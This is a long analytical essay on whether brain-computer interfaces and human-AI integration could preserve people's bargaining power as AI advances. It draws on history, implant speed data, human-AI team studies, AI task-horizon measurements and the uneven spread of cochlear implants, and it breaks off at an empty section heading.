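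Printing spread dissent more easily than it spread power. In 1525 rebellious German peasants printed their demands, the Twelve Articles, and some 25,000 copies circulated within months. The princes, whose armies didn't need the peasants' consent, killed perhaps 100,000 people in putting down the revolt. The Reformation broke the Pope's authority over much of Germany, and a good deal of that authority went to princes. A peace settlement in 1555 let each prince choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his territory.

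Other rulers learned to control presses. In 1557 the English crown gave a single London company near-total control over printing, which made it much easier to find and punish anyone who printed something unwelcome. Pre-publication licensing lapsed only in 1695, and the number of newspapers then grew quickly. In the Ottoman Empire, nobody ran a press for Turkish books in Arabic script until the 1720s, although Jewish printers had worked in Istanbul since the 1490s. Rubin attributes the delay to the sultans' dependence on religious scholars, who gave them legitimacy and would have lost influence if books had become cheap. Some historians doubt that the sultans ever issued a general ban and think low demand explains the delay.

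Competition among printers seems to have mattered too. Dittmar and Skipper Seabold found that Protestant ideas spread more in cities where several printers competed than in cities with only one. A prince could pressure a single printer, but if there were five, the one most eager for sales might still print what he wanted suppressed. This gives some support to the hope that competing implant makers would protect wearers better than a single one.

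Printing fits the participation argument least well of the four cases, because a press needed only a few workers and rulers did not need readers the way they needed soldiers. Readers mattered because cheap copies let them agree with one another without meeting, and so act together, but institutions determined the results.

### Tools that still needed people

The tool alone did not determine who ended up with power in any of these cases. High costs limited horses and literacy to a few people. When large numbers of people were needed, they had something to withhold, most clearly in the mass armies. Whether they gained anything from this depended on unions, guilds, parliaments and rival printers, which supports Acemoglu and Johnson. But technology also limited which political choices were possible. No reformer in 1700 could have created an army of 5 million citizens, because nobody could have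 fed it.

These four cases can't establish a law, especially since historians still argue about the causes of each, but they make it fairly plausible that rulers tend to concede more when they need many people who can organise and refuse to cooperate. They are much weaker evidence about a ruler who needs nobody, because there has never been one. A lance needed a rider, a railway needed drivers, and a printed page needed readers. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because it could eventually replace human thinking in almost every role, whereas earlier machines made people more productive or took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic.

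Others have more faith in institutions. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that writers on the long-term future underestimate how much markets and democracy have helped liberal societies avoid predicted crises. *Why Democracies Survive* supports them with evidence from 1920 to 2019. Over that period, economic development and competition between parties kept democracies going, and backsliding was followed by survival more often than by collapse. Norway is also an encouraging case, since it was already a settled democracy when it found a great deal of oil in 1969, and it remained one.

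All of this happened while governments still needed their citizens. Even Norway, which has oil, taxes nearly everyone who works there. A century of evidence from countries that needed workers therefore can't separate the effect of good institutions from the effect of needing workers. If the institutions themselves protect citizens, they should survive automation. If they lasted because voters were also workers and taxpayers, they might weaken slowly after automation, with elections continuing while officials paid less and less attention to the results. Institutions that people build while they are still needed probably have some staying power of their own, but no one knows how much.

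Brookings' *Is Democracy in Decline?* offers another explanation, based on relations between states: forms of government have often followed the strongest powers of the day. Democracy spread among Greek cities as Athens gained power, oligarchy spread as Sparta did, and communism rose and fell with the Soviet Union. This may be true, and it would make automation more worrying. If a state that needed few of its people became the strongest in the world, others would be under pressure to copy it, including some where voters had kept the government honest.

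The argument also assumes that AI gets good enough to replace people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped at tools that still needed operators, the historical cases would be a much better guide.

### Enhanced soldiers and workers

Suppose a country of 30 million people has 300,000 soldiers, a participation ratio of 1 per cent, and a new implant makes each soldier as effective as three. The government could keep all 300,000 and triple the army's strength, or it could keep its present strength with 100,000 soldiers, which would reduce the ratio to a third of 1 per cent. If a rival had the same implants and kept its army large, the government would probably have to do so too. Railways encouraged large armies in this way, because every great power that could field millions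 had to face others that could. Missiles encouraged smaller ones, because adding a missile often increased a country's strength more than adding a regiment.

Cost would also matter. Implants for all 300,000 soldiers would cost $3 billion at $10,000 each, or $300 billion at $1 million each. The higher price would push the government towards a small elite force, much as the price of twenty oxen once limited the number of knights.

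A knight's horse and estate helped him defy his king, but an enhanced soldier's implant would probably belong to the army, and she would depend on the army's technicians to keep it working. She might be worth ten ordinary soldiers and still be less able than any of them to refuse an order, even if she had accepted the implant freely. Relying on a few indispensable soldiers who can't refuse orders is about the worst arrangement for the distribution of power, because neither the public nor the army could then restrain the ruler.

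The sultans of Egypt relied on mamluks, soldiers they had bought as slaves and trained from boyhood. In 1250 the mamluks overthrew them and went on to rule Egypt for more than 250 years. Being needed gave the mamluks power, but they were a small group and didn't share it with the Egyptians. If an enhanced elite force could refuse a ruler's orders, it might also seize power and keep it for itself.

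For workers, the result depends on demand. If an implant lets each accountant do twice as much and clients want the same amount of accounting, firms will need half as many accountants. If lower prices lead clients to want three times as much, firms will need 50 per cent more. The economist James Bessen estimates that machines replaced 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century. Yet the number of American weavers grew for a long time, because people bought so much more cloth when it was cheap.

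The gains might go mainly to people who already have leverage. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes modelling by economists at the International Monetary Fund using data on British households. They found that AI was more likely to complement high-income jobs than replace them, and that high earners also owned the most wealth and stood to gain from rising returns on it. If implants followed the same pattern, they would make surgeons and executives more necessary while doing little for cleaners and drivers. Workers would be more valuable on average, but fewer people would be able to bargain.

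Wider access to implants would therefore not be enough. *disbelieve accept resist steer simplify or enhance* (2024), a blog post on responses to mass job loss, treats enhancement and steering technology to preserve valuable work for people as separate options. If the participation argument is right, enhancement may well fail without steering. Employers will pay for an enhanced worker only where she adds something that a machine alone doesn't, and Acemoglu and Johnson would say that the number of such jobs depends partly on what firms and governments choose to develop.

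A worker with an implant would also need to be able to leave her job. A skilled weaver who disliked her wages could take her skill to another mill, and several weavers who left together could stop production. If her employer owned and maintained the implant, the worker would have to leave part of her skill behind when she resigned. The implant might therefore double her value to the firm without helping her negotiate higher pay.

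## Whether a person joined to a machine can keep pace with AI

Anyone who joins a machine to stay competitive, such as a worker, soldier or investor, has bargaining power only while she adds something to what AI does alone. She may fall behind because her connection to the machine is too slow, which engineers can work on, or because her own thinking is too slow, which a better connection wouldn't change. Even if neither slows her down, she adds nothing to the quality of the work once the AI's judgement is better than hers.

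### How implants record and decode signals

Neurons communicate by firing brief electrical pulses. An electrode very close to a neuron can pick up its individual pulses, while one further away picks up the blurred activity of many neurons at once. Neuralink therefore uses a robot to insert thin, flexible threads of electrodes into the brain, as Silverman describes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. NEO's electrodes don't enter the brain, so they are gentler on the tissue but give a less detailed signal.

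A computer then has to learn what the pulses mean. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He is paralysed, and his speech is very hard to understand. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. When he tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting, and a language model picks the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000. The system keeps recalibrating in the background because the signals shift slowly.

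The decoder interprets his attempts to move his mouth, so he has to form each sentence much as he would to say it aloud. Most implants that control cursors or keyboards similarly decode attempted hand movements.

### The best results so far

The highest figures for cursor control are Neuralink's own, and they describe its best users. Able-bodied people typically use a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that several of the company's 21 participants had exceeded that range, and that one passed 10 bits per second within his first week. The man with ALS reached 2.9 bits per second, using electrodes that surgeons had placed mainly for speech.

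Text is slower. Two people with paralysis tested an implant that decodes attempted finger movements on an imaginary keyboard. The faster one reached 22 words per minute with 1.6 per cent of words wrong, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). Neuralink's participants have reached 40 words per minute with a similar method.

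The man with ALS averaged 56 words per minute over nearly two years and more than 3,800 hours of use at home. His carers take about 20 minutes a day to set up the system, and he has kept a full-time job while using it. When researchers asked him to copy sentences from a screen, the latest version got 99.2 per cent of the words right. Everyday conversation was harder, and he rated 53 per cent of his sentences as exactly right and corrected another 13 per cent himself. A further 26 per cent were mostly correct, leaving about 8 per cent wrong.

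A few systems have been faster. The review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* describes two results from 2023. One participant reached 78 words per minute with a quarter of the words wrong, and another reached 62 with 24 per cent wrong. Since then researchers have greatly reduced the errors, but the top speed has hardly changed.

Writing signals into the nervous system is further behind. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve through about twenty electrodes, and many of them can follow speech. *Tactile edges and motion via patterned microstimulation of the human somatosensory cortex* (Valle et al., 2025) describes how brain stimulation made two people with spinal injuries feel edges and movement on their own hands. In another 2025 trial, surgeons placed a light-sensitive chip under the retina of people with advanced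 macular degeneration. Of the 32 people tested a year later, 26 could see meaningfully better. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page listed the company's vision trial as upcoming. Researchers measured what people in these studies could feel or see, and did not report bits per second. These implants all restore senses. Nobody has used an implant to put a fact or an argument into someone's head, and current speech implants don't send any signals back to the brain.

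The number of people with implants that read brain activity is probably in the low hundreds. Silverman reports that Neuralink had more than 30 participants by November 2026, when American regulators approved the first large trial meant to support an application to sell such a device. China had about 120 people with implants, and university trials account for several dozen more.

No healthy person is publicly known to have such an implant now. Neuralink's active trials accept only people with quadriplegia or severe speech impairment. The closest case is the neurologist Phil Kennedy, who was healthy when he paid a surgeon in Belize to put electrodes in his brain in 2014. He temporarily lost the ability to speak, and surgeons removed most of the hardware within months.

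### Who supplied the gain

Some of the recent progress comes from AI that guesses what the user wants. In 2025, engineers at UCLA tested an interface that needs no surgery. The wearer has electrodes on the scalp, and an AI "copilot" infers the wearer's intention and helps to carry it out (UCLA Samueli, *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent*, 2025). Three able-bodied people and one paralysed person took part. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that, with the copilot, the able-bodied participants hit cursor targets 2.1 times as fast and the paralysed participant 3.9 times as fast. It also reports that the paralysed participant used a robotic arm to pick up and place blocks, succeeding 93 per cent of the time with the copilot and never finishing the task without it.

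Most of that gain seems to have come from the machine. Suppose a screen has eight targets. Choosing one takes only three bits, but steering a cursor to it with a noisy signal takes many small corrections. Once the copilot is fairly sure which target the person wants, it can do the steering. She then gets more done without sending information any faster. Researchers could measure her share by giving the copilot random noise in place of her brain signals. A copilot that could only guess would pick the right target one time in eight, so any accuracy above that with her real signals would be her contribution.

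Whether the gain came from her or from the copilot hardly matters to a paralysed person if the block ends up where she wants it, but it matters a great deal for keeping pace with AI. If the person contributes only the choice of target, a better copilot increases what the pair can do without making her any harder to replace.

The language model in a speech implant raises the same issue. It turns uncertain sounds into fluent English even when it guesses wrong. For the man with ALS, the system produced the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which he rated as mostly correct. Better models will make fewer such mistakes, but listeners will find the remaining ones harder to spot, because a plausible sentence sounds the same whether or not he intended it.

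### Ten bits per second

The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour, including perception and thought, runs at about 10 bits per second. They argue against the assumption behind Musk's case for Neuralink, that people think much faster than they can type.

One way to measure a person's information output is to ask how many different things the person could have done in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task. An expert typist produces 120 words per minute, which is ten characters a second at five characters per word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. How hard she hits the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

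Slow fingers don't seem to explain the result. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder memorized the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits per second, while hardly using his hands. Memory champions take in shuffled cards at about 18 bits per second and strings of binary digits at 5. By contrast, the light-sensitive cells in one eye can send more than a billion bits per second, nearly all of which the brain discards.

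The figure of 10 bits per second is a round number. Zheng and Meister list estimates of 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and up to 50 for recognising objects. For speech, they cite a study that found 39, about three times what their own method gives for listening. The two results differ because they depend on how predictable language is assumed to be. But even 50 bits per second is very slow by computer standards.

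Their conversion of one bit per character allows a comparison of implants with ordinary ways of producing text. The phone figure in the table comes from the review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, and the last row is the recommended pace for narrating a presentation.

| Way of producing text | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
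| Typing implant, faster of two users | 22 | 1.8 |
| Typing on a phone | 36 | 3.0 |
| Neuralink typing | 40 | 3.3 |
| Speech implant, everyday use at home | 56 | 4.7 |
| Speech implant, 2023 record | 78 | 6.5 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Speaking | 160 | 13 |

A healthy person with the best speech implant yet tested would produce text about half as fast as she could by talking to her phone. Future implants will be faster, but if Zheng and Meister are right, their speed will level off near the bottom of the table, at about three or four times the speed of typing on a phone. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and that a telephone would be fast enough for this.

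Critics object that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist there, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. The implant maker Paradromics similarly calculates that it takes about 465 bits per second to describe a person's posture by 14 joints, each in one of 10 positions and updated 10 times a second.

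That number assumes that every joint moves independently, which isn't how people walk. More importantly, someone directing an AI needs to convey decisions, and data on the angles of her joints would be of little use. The objection would be stronger if people absorbed a lot of useful information unconsciously. In reply, Zheng and Meister cite an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted to seeing a 40-degree range of orientations instead of 180, but that change amounts to only about two bits.

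A better objection is that nearly all of these measurements were made through the body. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, largely agrees with the estimate but grants that the brain might contain a faster stream of plans or meanings, whose speed nobody knows. An implant might find it. The hardware is probably not the obstacle, since Paradromics reports sending more than 200 bits per second through its device. But that benchmark measured how well recordings from sheep identified tones the animals heard, which is very different from reading out intentions.

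Reading thoughts earlier could also pick up words that a person decides not to say and actions that she cancels. Jiang argues that a decoded signal counts as her communication only after she has selected or confirmed it. If the machine waits for her to confirm, the pair is again limited to her speed. If it acts on whatever it detects, the pair is faster but she has less control over what it does, which defeats the purpose for anyone who wanted to merge in order to keep control.

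Similar limits apply to learning. Zheng and Meister estimate that a person who took in information day and night for a hundred years, at the speed of the best card memorisers, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. Stimulation might help people learn faster, but Jiang doubts that anyone could simply install a physical skill such as playing the piano, because the pattern in one pianist's brain fits her own hands, muscles and habits of correcting errors. He leaves open whether facts would be easier to install.

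An implant that did some of the thinking would get around the limit, and this is closer to what Musk means by a third layer of the mind. But the fast part would then be AI, and it would still be unclear what the slower human brain contributed. Zheng and Meister don't expect people to keep up. They note that today's roads suit drivers who process 10 bits per second, and they expect engineers to rebuild the roads for machines that process thousands of bits per second once the last human driver retires. People would then be wise, in their view, to stay off the roads.

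### What a slow partner costs

The 20-fold ceiling on a pair in which the person does 5 per cent of the work comes from a general formula:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Here *h* is the share of the job's original time that the person must still work herself, and *s* is how many times faster AI does the rest. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors.

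Suppose a job used to take 1,000 hours of human work. A person still does 5 per cent of it, which takes 50 hours, and AI does the rest 1,000 times faster than a person would, in 57 minutes. The whole job now takes about 51 hours, roughly 20 times faster than before. If a remarkable interface cut the person's 50 hours to 5, the job would take just under six hours, about 168 times faster than before. An AI doing the whole job at the same speed would finish in an hour.

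Handing nine tenths of her work to the AI would also cut the human share tenfold, and the job would then run about 167 times faster. The two arrangements are almost equally fast, but she still makes all of her original decisions with the better interface and only a tenth of them with the handover. A company that cared only about speed would have little reason to prefer the interface, especially if it required brain surgery.

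A tenfold gain is also optimistic. Moving from typing on a phone to the 10-bit limit would make her about three times as fast. The job would then run about 57 times faster than it originally did if she spent all 50 hours typing, or about 29 times faster if she spent half of them reading and thinking, which the interface wouldn't speed up.

She could supervise other jobs while the AI worked on this one. But each would need 50 hours of her time, so she could finish at most 40 jobs in a 2,000-hour working year, however many computers she had.

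Armed forces face this problem most acutely. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes why planners might want to give fighter pilots brain interfaces, though it warns against the idea. Handing weapons over to AI could be dangerous and wrong, and slowing the AI down could mean losing to a faster enemy, so improving the pilots may seem like a solution. Based on the figures above, an interface could save a pilot the moment it takes to press a button, but it probably wouldn't make the decision to press it much faster.

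The formula leaves out any improvement that human judgement makes to the result. Suppose an AI working alone can design a drug in an hour, and 10 per cent of its designs survive clinical trials that take several years. If 50 hours of a chemist's attention raised that to 15 per cent, drug companies would accept the delay. On a stock exchange, even a well-judged order would be worthless if it arrived 50 hours late. So how much slowness matters depends on the field, and on whether people still improve on what AI does alone.

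### The rise and fall of chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that were better than they were. Garry Kasparov, who lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, organised a contest the following year in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it using three ordinary computers, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that weak players who used machines well could beat strong players who used them less well.

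For some years afterwards, the best teams seem to have stayed ahead of computers alone. Computers calculated better than people but misjudged some long-term plans and blocked positions. Different programs had different weaknesses, and good teams knew which one to trust in which position. In *Average Is Over* (2013), the economist Tyler Cowen used freestyle chess as a model for future work. According to Kevin Kelly's *The Inevitable* (2016), teams won 53 games in a 2014 tournament and programs playing alone won 42.

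Programs have since lost most of the weaknesses that people used to correct. The best ones now have ratings at least 700 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak. Human and computer ratings are only roughly comparable, but on a single scale, a player 700 points behind would score about two points in a hundred games. The nearest surviving equivalent of freestyle is correspondence chess, in which players may consult programs and take days over a move. Nearly all games in its recent world championship finals have been draws. A diligent person may still add a little by choosing what to analyse, but two good programs playing without human help would probably draw most of those games too.

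People therefore kept contributing for perhaps fifteen years after the machines overtook them, which happens to match Licklider's guess of how long his partnership would be useful. Other fields may differ, because chess has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, which let programs improve by playing millions of games against themselves. People should contribute for longer where success is harder to define. But AI in general is improving much faster than chess programs were in 2005.

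### Experts with AI and AI alone

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Working together tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Teams also did relatively better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions, although few of the experiments tested creation. The AI systems in these experiments are now very old, so the averages are mainly of historical interest.

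The reason for the losses probably still applies. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right, and a doctor overrules it in 12. If she corrects 4 of its mistakes but replaces 8 of its right answers with wrong ones, the pair gets 86 right. She helps only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces, which gets harder as the AI improves because there are fewer mistakes for her to find.

Newer medical studies mostly fit this pattern:

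- McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, tested 20 clinicians on 302 difficult published cases. The AI alone included the right diagnosis in its top ten for 59 per cent of them. Clinicians using the AI managed 52 per cent.
- Goh and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 doctors decisions about treatment. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.
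- Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied nearly 1,300 members of the public. The AI models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of the test cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people without them.

The participants in the last study weren't experts. Many left out symptoms or failed to pick the right answer from the AI's suggestions. Part of their trouble was poor communication, so a better interface might have helped them more than it would help a doctor.

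*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025) describes an important exception. Zöller and colleagues collected separate diagnoses from doctors and AI models for more than 2,000 cases and combined them statistically, so nobody had to decide when to overrule the AI. The mixed groups beat groups of only doctors and groups of only AI, because doctors and AI tended to make different mistakes. This is a problem for advocates of merging, because people added the most when they formed their opinions independently of the AI, and a close connection between the two would make that harder.

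Newer models far surpass the ones used in all of these studies. Doctors may also know things that no test case includes, such as whether a patient actually takes his pills. But when the AI has the same information as the expert, the evidence suggests that a single expert who reviews its answers now often adds little and sometimes makes them worse.

### How long a task AI can finish alone

The research organisation METR measures AI models by their time horizon, the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, based on how long those tasks take a skilled person. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's estimates in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update found that the best models could finish tasks that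 take a person about a working week, so long as the answers could be checked. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which would make it about ten times longer each year.

*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though their doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

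Ramez Naam, who thought that brain interfaces for healthy people might take fifty years, doubts that the measure describes real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates that extend METR's results. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the estimated length is 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would close a 33-fold gap in about 18 months. Naam finds that real-world horizons are growing more slowly than this and that the gap is widening, so closing it would take longer. Implants' text speeds have barely changed since 2023, so the delay would have to be far longer for them to catch up.

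METR's results on judgement are more encouraging for people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can check the answers. Training one to choose a good research question is much harder, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was right.

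A person with good judgement is therefore still worth waiting for in such work, but she doesn't obviously need an implant, because she contributes a small number of good decisions and can type them. Bandwidth would matter most in fast, measurable work, where she adds least to what AI can do alone.

### Supplying goals without adding skill

A person who can no longer improve an AI's work can still decide what the work is for. A patient with cancer may know nothing about oncology, but only she can decide whether to give up a year of life to avoid six months of treatment. An AI might predict her choice better than her doctor could, but it would still be predicting what she wants, and she could change her mind.

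Communicating goals of this kind takes very little bandwidth. Choosing one of a thousand plans takes about 10 bits, and Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. At that rate, a person could send 36,000 bits of instructions in an hour. That is plenty for someone who knows what she wants, but most people discover some of what they want by looking at drafts, as Buterin did with his image generator.

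Checking the result is much slower. A plan of 300,000 words takes about 21 hours to read at 240 words per minute. If an AI produced one every hour, its owner could read about a twentieth of them even if she never slept. She would have to rely on summaries of the rest, probably from the same AI or another one. She would then be in charge only to the extent that the summaries were honest and she could still stop the work if they weren't. A faster implant wouldn't solve this, because the delay comes from the time she needs to understand the plans.

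People in this position might keep their power for a long time or lose it almost unnoticed. Every British law still needs the monarch's assent, and in principle the monarch could refuse, but none has since Queen Anne in 1708. Ministers write the laws and advise the monarch to approve them. As long as the monarch always agrees, the speed of the reply makes no difference.

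## Who would get the technology, and whether an early lead lasts

A person with an implant could fall behind AI and still be well ahead of a neighbour without one. The billions of human-AI symbiotes Musk envisions can balance one another only if nearly everyone gets the technology before its first users build a lasting lead. The spread of earlier technologies gives some idea of how likely that is.

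### Arriving sooner, used less

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) studied how 25 technologies, from spinning spindles to the internet, spread across 139 countries. The paper fitted a curve to each technology's use in each country over time. The curves have much the same shape everywhere, so two measures can describe how countries differ. A curve further to the right means the technology arrived later, and a lower curve means people use it less, even long after it arrived.

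Poor countries have been getting new technologies with less of a lag behind rich ones, but they have fallen further behind in how intensively they use them. The average delay between invention and arrival was 130 years for spindles, 14 for mobile phones and 6 for the internet, and it shrank about 40 per cent faster outside the West than in it. On the economists' fitted trend, non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1820 about 55 per cent as intensively as Western ones, and one invented in 1920 only about 33 per cent as intensively. The economists adjusted for the effect of income on demand, so the gap isn't just due to poor countries buying less of everything.

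The gap in technology use may have contributed a great deal to the income gap between countries. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri calculate that differences in how technologies spread can account for about three quarters of the increase. That estimate depends heavily on their model, and only 65 per cent of their country-and-technology pairs gave usable results.

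Fink, Menéndez and Raffo repeated the analysis with newer technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* and found that the gap in use is closing for those invented after 1990. But the finding comes from three generations of mobile network, and the data count everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. Actual use is much less equal. According to CADE's *Global internet use reaches 6 Billion*, people in wealthy countries use nearly eight times as much mobile data as people in poorer ones.

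Phones are still about the best example of a device reaching most of humanity. *Over four in five people worldwide own a mobile phone* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, reports that 82 per cent of people aged 10 and over worldwide own one. Ownership is above 95 per cent in high-income countries and 53 per cent in low-income ones. In Africa, 66 per cent of people own a phone but only 36 per cent are online.

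Most AI assistants need an internet connection, which roughly limits who can use them. The ITU reports that 94 per cent of people in high-income countries use the internet, against 23 per cent in low-income countries, so more than three quarters of people in the poorest countries presumably don't use an assistant directly. This is despite the fact that this loosest form of integration costs almost nothing to someone who already has a phone.

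### Cochlear implants

Cochlear implants are probably a better guide to brain implants than phones are, because they require an operation, fitting and years of aftercare. American regulators approved the first one in 1984. *Trends in Adult Cochlear Implant Access and Uptake* (D'Haese, Van de Heyning and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many of the people who could benefit had one 35 years later. For each country, it divided the number of implants by the number of people with profound or complete hearing loss.

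| Place | Share with an implant, 2019 |
|---|---|
| Australia | 25% |
| Netherlands | 21% |
| Switzerland | 20% |
| United States | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 6% |
| Brazil | 2% |
| Japan | 1.5% |
| South Africa | 1% |
| World | 2.5% |

These figures are rough. The lead author works for MED-EL, which makes cochlear implants, and published estimates for Swedish adults range from 1 to 13 per cent depending on the method. *Updated Guidelines for Best Practice in the Audiological Management of Adults* puts the worldwide figure at one in twenty. Even if the true share were twice that, nine in ten people who could benefit would not have an implant.

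Price partly determines who gets a cochlear implant. Suazo-Díaz, Aedo-Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *Equitable access to cochlear implants*, put the total cost for an uninsured person in the United States at $40,000 to $60,000. Some families travel to India, where they pay $21,000 to $30,000 including travel. In low-income countries, fewer than 1 per cent of candidates get an implant, partly because surgeons and audiologists are scarce. Speech therapy, hearing training and check-ups add further costs after the operation. *Integrating Computational Modelling into the Ecosystem of Cochlear Implantation* describes keeping the device working as a lifelong commitment of time and money.

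But Japan has public healthcare for everyone, and uptake there is hardly higher than in South Africa. D'Haese and colleagues blame fear of surgery and doctors who don't know which patients qualify, and note that some places with low uptake have no waiting list for adults. About 75 per cent of people with the most severe hearing loss use hearing aids, which need no operation. Hearing aids are also cheaper, so surgery can't explain the whole difference, but it seems to deter many people with a strong reason to want help.

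Rich countries can provide much wider access to implants when they try. Sorkin (2013), in *Access to cochlear implantation*, reported that 93 per cent of eligible children in Flanders had an implant, compared with about half in the United States.

Governments can also cut the price. In December 2024 China bought about 11,000 cochlear implants in one order, and Xinhua's *China's latest bulk procurement of medical consumables brings hope to many* (2024) reported that the average price would fall from over 200,000 yuan (about $27,800) to roughly 50,000. Yicai's *Cochlear Implant Prices Drop 75% in China's Fifth Round* lists large Austrian, American and Australian makers among the winning bidders, so foreign companies were willing to sell at a quarter of the old price. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reports that China's revised medical pricing guidelines also cover brain-computer interfaces.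 No company has yet had to price a brain implant for healthy buyers.

### Which one a brain implant would resemble

Today's brain implants resemble cochlear implants in nearly every way that affects access, and they need more delicate surgery. The world has about 70,000 neurosurgeons. If each put in two implants every working day and did nothing else, they would need about 29 years to reach a billion people. Surgical robots like Neuralink's could shorten this a lot, but people would still have to build the robots, staff the clinics and treat complications.

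Demand for an implant that improved memory might be very different, though. Many candidates for a cochlear implant are elderly and have never heard that they qualify, whereas every ambitious student would hear about a memory implant. A market of billions would also give makers more reason to design for cheap mass production. And if a device that needs no surgery, like the one Subsense is attempting, ever worked, it could spread more like a phone. A headset might reach most people within a couple of decades, while an implant could easily remain a product for rich countries for much longer. This weakens the case that integration spreads power, because its advocates mostly think that people will need the closer kinds of integration.

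### Why wide access may not equalise

Even a cheap device could leave people as unequal as before, because much of its benefit would be positional, meaning that it depends on having an advantage over others. Suppose 100 lawyers share $10 million a year in fees, or $100,000 each, and an implant that costs $20,000 a year doubles its wearer's share relative to everyone else's. The first lawyer to get one collects about $198,000 in fees. If all 100 get one, each collects $100,000 again but is $20,000 worse off after paying for the implant. No lawyer would gain by giving hers up alone, because she would save $20,000 but lose about $50,000 in fees.

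The gain from adopting the implant shrinks as it spreads, from about $98,000 in extra fees for the first lawyer to about $50,000 for the last. But the harm to anyone who can't adopt it grows. A lawyer who can't afford an implant loses about $1,000 when one colleague gets it, but half her income once the other 99 have it. Raising access from 10 per cent to 90 per cent could therefore make the remaining tenth much worse off, which is a reason to care about how the last people get the device as well as the first.

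The philosopher Allen Buchanan, who argued that unequal ability need not mean unequal rights, takes this kind of exclusion seriously. In *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation*, Buchanan, Cole and Keohane (2009) imagine most people becoming "enhanced cooperators" who communicate and coordinate in a new and far more productive way. People without the enhancements might be unable to take part in the most important kinds of work, and would in effect be "the newly disabled". Buchanan and his colleagues reason that if society owes wheelchair users a ramp into the courthouse, it also owes something to people without the enhancements. Their argument doesn't require anyone to become poorer. A financially comfortable person would still lose most of her influence if nobody could usefully work with her.

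Upgrades could keep a gap open even after everyone has some device. A survey that only counts users would miss this gap, because it would treat someone with a ten-year-old implant the same as someone with the latest one. Latecomers have one advantage, which is that they start with a better model, while early adopters may need another operation to replace theirs. Many poor countries similarly skipped landlines and went straight to mobile phones. But if the improvements come from AI in the cloud, no one needs an operation to upgrade, and the advantage goes to whoever can pay for the most computing each month.

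### Shared gains

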